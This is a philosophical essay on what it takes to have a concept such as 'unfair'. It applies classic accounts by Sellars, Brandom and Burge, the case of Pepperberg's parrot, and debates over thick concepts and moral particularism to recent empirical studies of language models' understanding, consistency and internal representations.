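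Sellars imposes a similar requirement on knowledge by observation. For Jones's report that something is green to express knowledge, it must be reliable, and Jones must know that such reports are reliable. Sellars holds that to say Jones knows something is to place what he says in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims. The requirement seems to start a regress, because Jones would need earlier knowledge by observation to learn that his reports are reliable. Sellars replies that Jones can now cite what happened on earlier occasions as evidence, even though he didn't know anything by observation at the time.

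This standard is motivated by the fact that concepts can be misapplied. Thunder regularly follows lightning, but it isn't following a rule, so its absence wouldn't be a mistake. A speaker who treats her answers as open to correction at least distinguishes what she said from what she should have said.

Fodor doesn't accept that thinking has to involve norms. In Proust's novel, Swann can't stop thinking about Odette, and Fodor says this is just a fact about him. Nobody needs to evaluate Swann's thoughts for him to have them. That seems right about Swann at a given time. It is less clear that his thoughts could be about Odette in particular if nothing he did or said would ever count as confusing her with somebody else.

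Answerability is also hard to observe, because a learner that accepts every correction may only be agreeable. If the teacher rejects a correct verdict on story 37, a learner that understands unfairness should sometimes defend it. So a fair test would include some bad corrections and ask the learner for its reasons whether or not it changed its mind.

### A parrot that could count

The higher standards appear to deny concepts to animals and babies. Dummett imagined a dog that stands its ground against one attacking dog but runs from two or more. According to Nelson, Dummett held that nothing a dog could do would justify crediting it with concepts of number, and that animals have only "proto-thoughts". Many scientists who study animals use the word "concept" more broadly, often for any behaviour that generalises across a category.

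Nelson accepts Brandom's standard for the sake of argument and claims that a real parrot met it. Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years with Alex, an African grey who learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six. Nelson concedes that Alex's colour words might not convince Brandom, so he relies more on Alex's answers to the question "How many?" Alex had to know what to count before he could answer, which meant connecting a number with a category. Nelson treats this as grasping an inferential connection.

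One worry is that Alex was picking up hints from people, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' movements. Nelson answers that Pepperberg controlled for such cues in many ways. Another worry is that Alex grasped too few connections to have concepts. Nelson thinks further experiments answer this too, but a bird that can count corks may not know that being red rules out being green. The case suggests that a learner can meet the inferential standard for some words and not others, so one should test each concept separately.

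Defenders of the higher standards say they don't mean to disparage animals. Wanderer (2008), in *Parrots*, explains that Brandom wants to understand the criteria by which people treat one another as fellow thinkers, not to list what animals can't do. Brandom is also willing to let others call labels "concepts", provided they don't assume that a creature with a label understands what follows from it. So part of the disagreement is about how to use the word. His warning is still useful for machines, because an engineer who sees a network sort examples well may easily assume that it can reason about them.

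### The man with arthritis in his thigh

Human adults can also fall short of the higher standards. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it stiffens the joints and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, he is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

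Burge then imagines that the man's life and body were exactly the same up to that visit, but that his community used "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. In that case, Burge argues, the man would have had no beliefs about arthritis. The word wouldn't have meant *arthritis* in his community, and he would have had no other word for arthritis. His belief about his thigh might well have been true. Nothing inside him differs between the two cases, so Burge concludes that what he thinks depends partly on the people around him.

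In the original case, the man has the concept *arthritis* despite a mistake about its definition. *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* reports that Burge has convinced most philosophers that a person can think with a concept she hasn't fully mastered. The usual explanation is that the man defers. As McKinsey describes the case, he accepts his doctor's authority about the word. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* also presents another possible reading, in which the man began with his own concept, which covered his thigh as well as his joints, and the doctor's correction replaced it with the concept *arthritis*.

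The man's own behaviour favours Burge. He thinks he was wrong about arthritis, and doesn't tell the doctor that they mean different things by the word. If he had merely swapped one concept for another, he would have had no reason to give up his earlier belief, since it might have been true of the ailment he had in mind.

Deference can make up for a gap in what someone knows, but it probably can't replace everything else that having a concept requires. The patient already connects arthritis with joints, pain and doctors, and when he stops believing he has it in his thigh, he sees that the pain there needs another explanation. A parrot that stopped saying "red" after a scolding wouldn't be deferring in this sense. When a learner is corrected about *unfair*, we should therefore check whether its other judgments change in sensible ways, as well as the one that was corrected.

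The patient also shows that a learner doesn't have to meet these standards in a fixed order. He accepts correction well but gets an important inference wrong. Putnam would have failed a sorting test for elms, but he could still reason about them. A learner that fails one of the tests below may therefore have some grasp of the concept, and one that passes only the sorting test may have very little.

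| Standard | What it requires for *unfair* | An observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or tracking | Responding to unfairness itself, rather than to something that usually goes with it | Present cases that separate the two, such as equal bonuses for unequal work |
| Generality constraint | Being able to think of many different things as unfair | Ask about a tax, a queue or the teacher's own marking |
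| Possession conditions | Finding certain basic inferences compelling without working them out | See whether it moves from "unfair" to "somebody has grounds for complaint" in any wording |
| Inferential role | Knowing what supports the verdict, what follows from it and what it rules out | Ask whether a division can be unfair but legal, or unfair to nobody |
| Answerability | Giving reasons and treating the verdict as open to correction | Challenge right and wrong verdicts, and see whether it gives way only to good reasons |

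## Do today's AI models have concepts by these standards?

A current chatbot, if asked whether a division can be unfair but legal, will almost certainly say yes and give an example. It will also say that an unfair division gives somebody grounds for complaint. But its training text contains many such statements, so one good answer is weak evidence that it has the concept. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model's success on a task is only defeasible evidence of the ability behind it. The training data may include the test questions, or the model may rely on a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answers. A model that has the ability may also fail for unrelated reasons.

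Researchers therefore look for tests that a model would probably fail if it were only imitating. Some tests check whether several of the model's answers are consistent with each other, and others examine what happens inside the model.

### Defining a haiku and recognising one

If a pupil defines a haiku correctly, her teacher will expect her to recognise one too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is reasonable for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the error.

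They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or a poem, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f**, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *F*ₕ:

if *f*(*x*) = *f**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f**

The sixteen kinds of division from earlier show how much depends on *F*ₕ. Suppose an examiner wants to find out whether pupils have learned "fair exactly when the shares are equal", and every pupil has one of the ten simple candidates. Two questions are enough. She asks about a division with equal shares and none of the other three features, and the answer "fair" rules out five candidates. Then she asks about a division with none of the four features, and "unfair" rules out four more. But if a machine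 could have any of the 65,536 possible concepts, 16,384 (2^14) of them would pass the same exam. Mancoridis and colleagues call it *potemkin understanding* when a model answers a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models released between spring 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27.5 per cent of examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent (the published figure is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). They also failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to write an example that met certain conditions, or edit a text so that it became an example or stopped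 being one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 23 per cent of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL on 62 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, made the fewest mistakes in classification but tied for the most in editing.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained how an ABAB rhyme scheme works, then wrote words that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that they didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the mistake would be unlikely to make it.

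People may also make some of the models' other mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how well people do on the same tasks. For the biases, they used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled each one. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts about some of those posts. Without human scores, we can't tell how many of the models' errors come from misunderstandings that people wouldn't have and how many come from hard examples.

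The framework also sets a high standard, since a model must be right about every piece of text to understand a concept. Most philosophers think Burge's patient had the concept *arthritis* even though he wrongly believed he had it in his thigh. But his use of the word matched his mistaken idea of it, whereas GPT-4o had the right idea of ABAB and didn't apply it when writing. GPT-4o seems to lack a connection between abilities, and such connections are central to Crane's account of concepts.

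### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that misapplies a concept may have a steady but mistaken idea of it, or different ideas on different occasions. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example of the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32 per cent and o3-mini at 1.5 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models have conflicting notions of the same concept. This explanation fits GPT-4o well, but DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2 per cent of the time and still got about half of its edits wrong, so its errors must have another cause.

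Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. To catch models that approve of everything, the test also had the model write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses any mistakes that the model approves. I would be more cautious, because the test also counts cases where a model tries to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a right one and grades it correctly. That model may only have followed an instruction badly.

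*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this kind of test to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. It covered 491 concepts from exam questions in medicine, finance and other subjects. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed several of its attributes, and later denied that the line had all of them.

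Agreement varied a lot between models and between tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example they had given, but 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. GPT-4o, which often gave contradictory answers in the 2025 study, scored close to 1 on several of the new tests. The later study used different questions and different concepts, which the models had named. A model's consistency score therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers measure consistency.

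Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested whether more self-consistent models are more reliable. They used a set of medical mistakes that language models had made and doctors had confirmed, and recorded how often each model repeated them. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on ordinary medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake (the coefficient is 1.116, and *e*^1.116 ≈ 3.05).

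This result comes from comparing ten models with one another. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict how many mistakes the model made with that concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. A model that approves of most things could give consistent answers and also approve of medical advice that leaves out a warning.

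Still, the finding shouldn't be very surprising, because someone who believes that haikus have an eight-syllable middle line will agree with herself every time. Self-agreement is some evidence that a learner has a stable concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is the same as the teacher's. The 2026 tests also don't compare definitions with use, so they can't show whether newer models have fewer potemkins than 2024 models.

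### What follows from "bears"

Consistency tests reveal little about whether a model draws the right conclusions from a sentence. In 2002 Susan Gelman, Jon Star and Jonathan Flukes studied a subtle case of such inference in four-year-olds and adults. People who hear that *all bears* have some new property readily expect the next bear to have it. They expect it somewhat less after hearing that *bears* have the property, and least after hearing that *some bears* do. The plain plural here describes a kind and allows exceptions. Nothing in the grammar marks this use, since "Mosquitoes are torturing me" also has a plain plural and isn't about mosquitoes in general.

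Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with small models that process both pictures and text. Like Gelman's team, they first tested for the knowledge the experiment required. The ten models had to recognise objects in photographs and answer simple questions about *all* and *some*. When told that there were 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them were red, many models answered that not all the blocks were red. Only two models passed, both versions of Qwen3-VL, which dates from 2025.

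These two then learned that bears, or members of 99 other categories, had an invented property such as being "daxable" or having "the T9 hormone". The researchers asked whether a particular bear had the property and measured the probability each model gave to "yes". Like people, both models gave "yes" the highest probability after statements with *all*, a lower one after the plain plural and the lowest after *some*, whether they saw a picture of the bear or only read about "my bear".

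The models had already passed a test on *all* and *some*, so they were likely to put these two in the right order. Their placing the plain plural between them is more informative. The models seem to have learned from how people use such sentences which inferences they support. But because the pattern holds for any noun, it is better evidence that the models grasp *all*, *some* and the idea of a kind than that they grasp the concept *bear*.

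Peacocke's standard requires inferences that a thinker finds compelling because of their form, whatever they are about. In a neural network, researchers can look for a part that makes such inferences. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models can form a *circuit*, a small part of the network that does a particular job, for syllogisms about any subject. But when the conclusion conflicted with something the model had learned about the world, other parts of the network could override the circuit. People have the same weakness, and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that language models get such problems right and wrong in much the same pattern as people. At least some of the models' errors are therefore like human ones, so the evidence is more mixed than the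 potemkins suggest.

Researchers have mostly tested the generality constraint on small networks, because a large model has probably already seen almost every kind of sentence. They train the network on an artificial language and hold back certain combinations for the test. Millière and Buckner report that such networks are almost perfect at putting a familiar word into a familiar structure, but Yao and Koller (2022) found that they fail almost completely when the structure is new, for instance when phrases are nested more deeply than in training. A later study traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test, and the networks did much better without them. Applying *unfair* to a queue or an exam mainly requires the easier ability, since "The queue is unfair" has a familiar structure.

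### Concepts from text alone

The tests so far judge a model by its answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined how models arrange concepts internally. They mainly used the base version of LLaMA3-70B (2024), which was trained only to predict text, without fine-tuning. They gave it descriptions such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and asked for the word. It gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time after one worked example and 89.4 per cent after 24.

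They then tried to mislead the model by giving it the description it was about to be tested on, paired with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of *other* words, it increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word. A person who has the concept of fairness would probably object to a wrong label on story 37, and the model did something similar. But it was only reading the examples. The result might have been different if a training program had used the wrong label to change the model's weights.

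While the model worked on each description, Xu and colleagues recorded the list of numbers inside it that represented the concept. The similarity between pairs of lists matched people's ratings of word pairs quite well, with a correlation of 0.78, against 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list. By comparing each list with the average for each category, they could sort objects into categories such as animals and food with 91 per cent accuracy. They could also predict how people rank things on particular scales, such as animals by speed. The predictions correlated well with people's ratings on 48 of the 52 scales, and least well for clothing by age.

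The match was weaker when people had to choose the odd one out of three pictured objects. Choices based on the model's similarities matched people's 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would match 33 per cent of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no method could exceed about 68 per cent. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text.

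These results support Otsuka's idea that a concept can be a region in a network's latent space, and they show that text alone can produce an arrangement much like ours. Models whose arrangement was closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on tests of language and reasoning. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a model uses this arrangement when it answers. Xu and colleagues say that models may not use it when they write ordinary text, and suggest that this could explain some of the models' mistakes. It could also explain GPT-4o's rhyme, if the model had the right idea available but didn't use it when writing.

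### Finding a concept inside a network

Suppose an engineer wants to find *fair* inside a language model. As the model processes a story, each layer produces a list of numbers *h*, called its activations. The engineer looks for a *direction* *v*, another list of the same length, such that the score *h* · *v* (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) is high for fair divisions and low for unfair ones. A *probe* is a small program that learns such a direction from labelled examples. Other methods find many directions without labels, by describing each *h* as a combination of a few of them. Researchers often call these directions *features* and name them from the texts that score high on them.

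If the probe also works on new stories, the activations carry information about fairness, or about something that usually goes with it. A probe trained on the hundred stories faces the same problem as the original learner, because a direction for *equal* would separate most of the stories too. This happens in practice. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, so they were presumably detecting something that merely accompanied truth in the original set.

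A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, any more than a tree uses its rings. To find out whether the model does, the engineer can change the activations and let the model continue. If *v* has length 1, she can remove its part of the activations or add more of it:

*h* (removed) = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

*h* (added) = *h* + *α* *v*

The number *α* sets the size of the change. If removing the direction makes the model stop distinguishing fair from unfair divisions without harming its other abilities, the model was probably relying on that direction. Lasri and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on grammar. When they erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural, the model became worse at choosing the right verb form.

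In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Probes could still read the state of the board from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations so that the probe read one square differently, the network predicted moves that would have been legal on the altered board. That wouldn't have happened if the activations had only been correlated with the board state. But later work suggested that the network tracks the board with many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent method. So even a representation that a network uses may fail in unfamiliar positions.

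Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be able to be wrong, and they describe a way to test for this. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular noun. An engineer checks whether the probe classifies the noun as plural, then shifts the activations towards "singular". If the model now writes a singular verb, the original mistake probably came from a false representation of the noun. But this test works only if we already have a reason to say that the state is *supposed* to track singular and plural. Without that reason, the state is just responding to something more complicated, and we can't call it mistaken.

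Many philosophers would say that a state gets this purpose from the process that produced it. Training a model to predict text selects for states that track other words. Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that later training on people's preferences can also select for states that track the world, because people prefer accurate answers. This partly answers Kripke's sceptic, who objected that what a machine will do doesn't settle what it ought to do. For *fair*, though, the training selects for whatever the raters preferred, and they may have preferred the wrong thing.

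A probe gives evidence about content, and a successful intervention adds evidence that the content affects what the model does. Whether the model has the concept depends on how much of its behavior the content affects. If changing a direction changed only whether the model printed "fair" or "unfair", the model's response would be like a parrot's. The evidence for a concept would be better if the change also affected what the model recommended, whom it said could complain, and what it offered as a remedy.

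### Can a model borrow the meaning of a word?

Some philosophers think models can have content without any of this machinery. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), imagine a program that gives a woman a poor credit score. They argue that what its output is about depends more on the program's history and surroundings than on its internal workings. They start from theories like Kripke's and Putnam's and remove the parts that apply only to humans.

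Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) make a similar argument about language models. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms because of its connection with people who could identify them. A model's training text also came from those people, so perhaps its "elm" refers to elms too. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a model has never seen a tree.

Kripke, however, thought a speaker must *intend* to use a name as the people she got it from did. Millière and Buckner describe several replies to this difficulty. Koch (2025) thinks a model's design can replace the intention, since its makers built it to continue patterns of use. Pepp (2025) thinks no intention is necessary, and that mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise a harder case, in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. The model can't have inherited the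 reference of those names from anyone. Lederman and Mahowald suggest we may need to credit models with intentions after all, if that best explains what models do.

If externalists are right, a potemkin doesn't stop a model's word from meaning what ours does. GPT-4o's "rhyme" would be about rhyme even when the model failed to write one, much as the patient's "arthritis" was about arthritis. But this settles only the concept's content, not whether the model can reason with the concept, as the patient could. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* makes a related argument, that a model might refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims.

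Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further. As Millière and Buckner explain, they argue that because we constantly and sincerely say that language models answer questions, we have good reason to believe it. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so we would also have reason to credit models with those. One might reply that drivers also say that the satnav *thinks* they are on the motorway. The argument can also be reversed, because if answering requires a whole network of beliefs, evidence that the beliefs are missing or incoherent is evidence that the model isn't really answering. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) doubt that models have stable beliefs, roughly because their answers change with the wording of the question.

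Some words may also get their meaning from something other than reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that "justice" has no clear referent, and suggest that its meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. A model could learn those relations from text. It is still an open question whether the statistical relations a model learns between words are the inferential relations this theory requires.

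### Ratings, corrections and commitments

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's account fits language models better than its rivals do, even though his own parrot example seems to count against them. Brandom, following Sellars, thinks that the basic inferences are *material* ones, such as from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". These depend on what the words mean and don't need the added premise that all apples are fruit. A language model also learns such inferences directly from use, without a list of logical rules. Its training text doesn't mark which sentences are true by definition and which just happen to be true, so the model treats both the same way. Fodor counted the lack of this distinction against theories like Brandom's, but Arai and Tsugawa think it describes language models correctly.

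They also find a place for norms. After the initial training, developers often ask people to compare two of a model's answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and pick the better one. From many such choices, a second network learns to give each answer a score *r*. Training reduces this loss, averaged over the comparisons:

−ln σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer))

Here σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training then adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces answers with higher scores, without moving too far from how it wrote before. Arai and Tsugawa compare a low rating to the sanctions a community uses to enforce its norms, and propose that truth for a chatbot is what emerges as acceptable from such exchanges.

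This proposal has the same weakness as Kripke's sceptical solution. Arai and Tsugawa observe that if people consistently rated a model's ethical answers low, it would probably start giving unethical ones. If correctness is just what the raters' practice endorses, it is hard to say what would be wrong with those answers. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge a poor fit between Brandom's theory, which deals in separate propositions, and a network, which works with continuous numbers. Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether language models qualify.

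"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" starts from the same account and reaches the opposite conclusion. Sambrotta (2026), who defends the article in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, says it relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving as the rule requires. When we treat a child's statement as wrong, we hold her to a commitment, which she must defend or give up. On this view, training a model only changes which words it is likely to produce, so a chatbot that gives reasons or takes back a claim is simulating assertion. Sambrotta calls the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody is committed to them.

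Part of this argument seems unsupported. Training adjusts the probabilities of words, but that doesn't mean the trained model has learned *only* facts about words. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because the goal of training is not a full description of what training produced. The Othello network was also trained only to predict the next move, and it learned to keep track of the board.

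Sambrotta has a stronger point about responsibility. If a colleague says that a rota is unfair and is wrong, others trust her a little less and can remind her next week of what she said. A chatbot may apologise for a false claim and then repeat it in its next conversation. The courtesy that Meredith Williams described may help a toddler become responsible for her words, but so far it doesn't seem to have had that effect on chatbots.

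### Which of these disagreements could an experiment settle?

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026) argues that disputes about whether models take part in language conflate several dimensions of meaning and agency. It builds on Huw Price's distinction between representing something by tracking it in the environment and representing it through a role in inference. A learner can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, a text-only model may know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red things aren't green, but differ from us on which colours look alike.

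Some of the disagreements are about facts and can be tested. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right that models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, then people who can define the sunk cost fallacy should do much better with the Reddit posts than the models did. Researchers could check this by giving such people the same posts. They could also repeat the comparison of definitions with use on the models of 2026, and test whether disrupting the arrangement that Xu and colleagues found changes how a model writes.

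Arai and Tsugawa agree with Sambrotta that people rate a model's answers and that a program then changes its weights. They disagree about whether this counts as holding the model to a norm, and another measurement of the weights wouldn't settle the question. The dispute about whether borrowing a word requires an intention is similar, at least where both sides agree about how the model works.

In other cases it is hard to separate the two. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated a single answer by Claude Sonnet, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, as a set of commitments. He then asked the model to suppose a study had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. It stayed coherent and talked about revising its view, but it didn't clearly withdraw what it had said. One answer from one model is very little evidence, and a larger study might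 find that newer models withdraw their claims cleanly and keep to the change. If so, someone who thinks having a concept consists in such abilities should be more willing to say that these models have the concept. Sambrotta holds that no behaviour alone could show this, and would presumably call the improvement a better simulation.

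## Are concepts of value harder to learn from examples than other concepts?

Much of the evidence about language models concerns concepts like *haiku* and *bear*, which people can apply without approving or disapproving of anything, but someone who calls a division *fair* normally speaks in its favour. Kirchin (2003), in *Particularism, Generalism and the Counting Argument*, explains the usual distinction between *thin* and *thick* evaluative concepts. Thin concepts, such as *good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong*, mostly evaluate. Thick concepts, such as *honest*, *cruel* and *fair*, both describe and evaluate. If you hear that Pete is good, you learn little except that the speaker approves of him, whereas if you hear that he is honest, you also learn what sort of thing he does.

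Some philosophers think that a learner who neither shares nor understands the evaluation expressed by the word "cruel" will eventually misjudge which things are cruel, however many examples it has seen. Others think that people learn concepts of value from examples much as they learn other concepts.

### What do cruel acts have in common?

Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes this list from Margaret Little, who comments that we can't say what these acts share, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. The paper also quotes Kirchin's example of a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder after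 all. We could go on adding such details indefinitely.

John McDowell made the general point in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He was arguing against philosophers who divide a thick concept, such as cruelty, into a description and an attitude, such as disapproval. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* explains that, on their account, a person could master the descriptive part without making the evaluation. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, but this doesn't guarantee that cruel acts share anything that one could describe without evaluating them. An outsider might study a long list of cruel acts and still find no descriptive rule that picks out the next one. Philosophers now call this idea *shapelessness*.

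Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, gives a reason to believe that cruel acts have no descriptive shape. If they had one, an outsider could learn to use "cruel" exactly as insiders do without ever engaging with their evaluations, which she finds implausible. Language models make that intuition harder to rely on, because they use such words fluently and it is far from clear that they evaluate anything.

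Shapelessness could be the weaker claim that the *meaning* of "cruel" doesn't include a descriptive rule. It could also be the stronger claim that cruel acts share no descriptive pattern, even one we could discover only after long inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that, under the weaker claim, someone who knows which acts are cruel could still find out later what unites them. Only the stronger claim threatens a learner that works from examples, because such a learner needs the cases to share a pattern, whether or not the pattern is part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen found no direct argument for the stronger claim, and McDowell said only that he was removing a prejudice against it.

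Väyrynen mainly objects that shapelessness isn't special to values. Nobody has defined *horse* or *red* in independent terms either. *Painful* isn't evaluative, yet it seems just as hard to define without using the concept of pain. Biologists classify parts of the body by their role in development, and that role may survive the loss of a gene, so these parts may not form a group at the level of genes. If people can learn *horse* and *painful* from examples, shapelessness alone doesn't explain why *cruel* should be harder.

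McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects even though physics gives no reason to group them together. People learn the concept easily once they know what tin openers are for. Similarly, an outsider who can't follow the insiders' use of "cruel" may need to learn why they have the word, which another hundred examples might not teach him.

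### Must there be a pattern to learn?

A person's verdict on an act can change several times as she learns more about it. Suppose she hears that somebody broke a promise, and thinks this was wrong. She then learns that he had to break it to save a life, and decides that it was right. Later she finds out that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) give this example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They argue that since descriptive information guides our moral verdicts, there must be a pattern that connects the two. We learn "right" from a finite number of cases and apply it to new ones. If the right acts had nothing descriptive in common, we could learn nothing from the first cases that would apply to the new ones.

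One reply is that right acts share the property of being right, and that people learn to see this property through experience. McDowell described a good person as one who sees situations in a distinctive way. But people learn about an act from what they see and hear, or from someone's description, so there must be some way to get from that information to the judgment that the act is right.

Jonathan Dancy, who did most to develop the position that Jackson, Pettit and Smith attack, suggested in 1999 that learners might acquire such concepts through prototypes, the typical cases that they remember or average. A neural network can sort new cases by their likeness to old ones without containing a rule that anyone could write down. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu also defends shapelessness and concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling argument against it.

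Both sides may be partly right. A person's brain is finite, so her verdicts must follow some pattern. A network that sorts by likeness to prototypes also follows one, even if nobody can state it. But the pattern in her verdicts could be nearly as complicated as she is, since it might depend on her sympathies and her memories of being hurt, and it would include her mistakes. The argument gives good reason to think a machine could learn to predict her verdicts, but it doesn't show that the acts that really are right follow a descriptive pattern.

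### When a reason changes sides

Dancy's position is called *particularism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, its strongest defensible version is that there may be some moral principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them. Opponents of particularism are called *generalists*.

The best-known argument for particularism is that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Dancy calls this *holism* about reasons. We usually have a reason to make a remark if it is funny, but that may be no reason if the joke would hurt somebody. Kirchin gives the example of pleasure, which often counts in favour of doing something, though some people think that the pleasure hunters take in killing a fox makes the hunt worse. Dancy thinks that even thick features can behave like this. It may be considerate to wipe a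 torturer's brow, but in his view that gives nobody a reason to do it.

Holism would make learning from examples harder. Suppose a learner describes each act by 20 yes-or-no features. If each feature always counts in the same direction, for or against an act, the learner has 20 directions to learn. If a feature's direction can depend on the other 19 in any way, the learner has to learn that direction for each of 2^19 = 524,288 combinations, and do the same for all 20 features.

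Generalists reply that real moral reasons are much more orderly than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it rules out principles, because a principle can state when a feature counts and when it doesn't. They think people can judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of features matter and a finite number of circumstances change how they matter in regular ways. In the example, if each feature's direction depended on only two others, there would be four combinations for each feature and 80 in all. The learner would still have to find out which two mattered for each feature, but a reasonable number of examples might be enough.

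Roger Crisp adds that particularists can't easily explain why it so often matters that an act causes serious harm, but never matters that it happens on a Tuesday. Kirchin calls this the Counting argument and accepts that it is a serious challenge, but thinks particularists can meet it. Whichever side is right about the exceptions, it helps a learner that some features nearly always matter.

Particularists also need to explain how one case can teach us anything about another. Nate Jackson, in *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases*, points out that if they are right, we can't infer that a feature will matter in an actual case because it mattered in an imaginary one. He thinks John Dewey's account of imagination explains how people still learn from imaginary cases better than Dancy's does. According to Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy's answer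 is that experience gives us principles that serve as "reminders" of the importance a feature can have. Parents may teach in a similar way when they say "stealing is wrong", which allows exceptions just as "bears are brown" does. Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are generalisations of this sort.

### The parent's examples and the parent's mistakes

Even if fair acts follow a pattern, the teacher's verdicts may follow a slightly different one. Ronald Dworkin, writing about the American Constitution in The New York Review of Books, imagines telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he has never considered. He also accepts that he may be wrong about one of the examples. If a child convinces him that an act he had thought fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered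 it all along.

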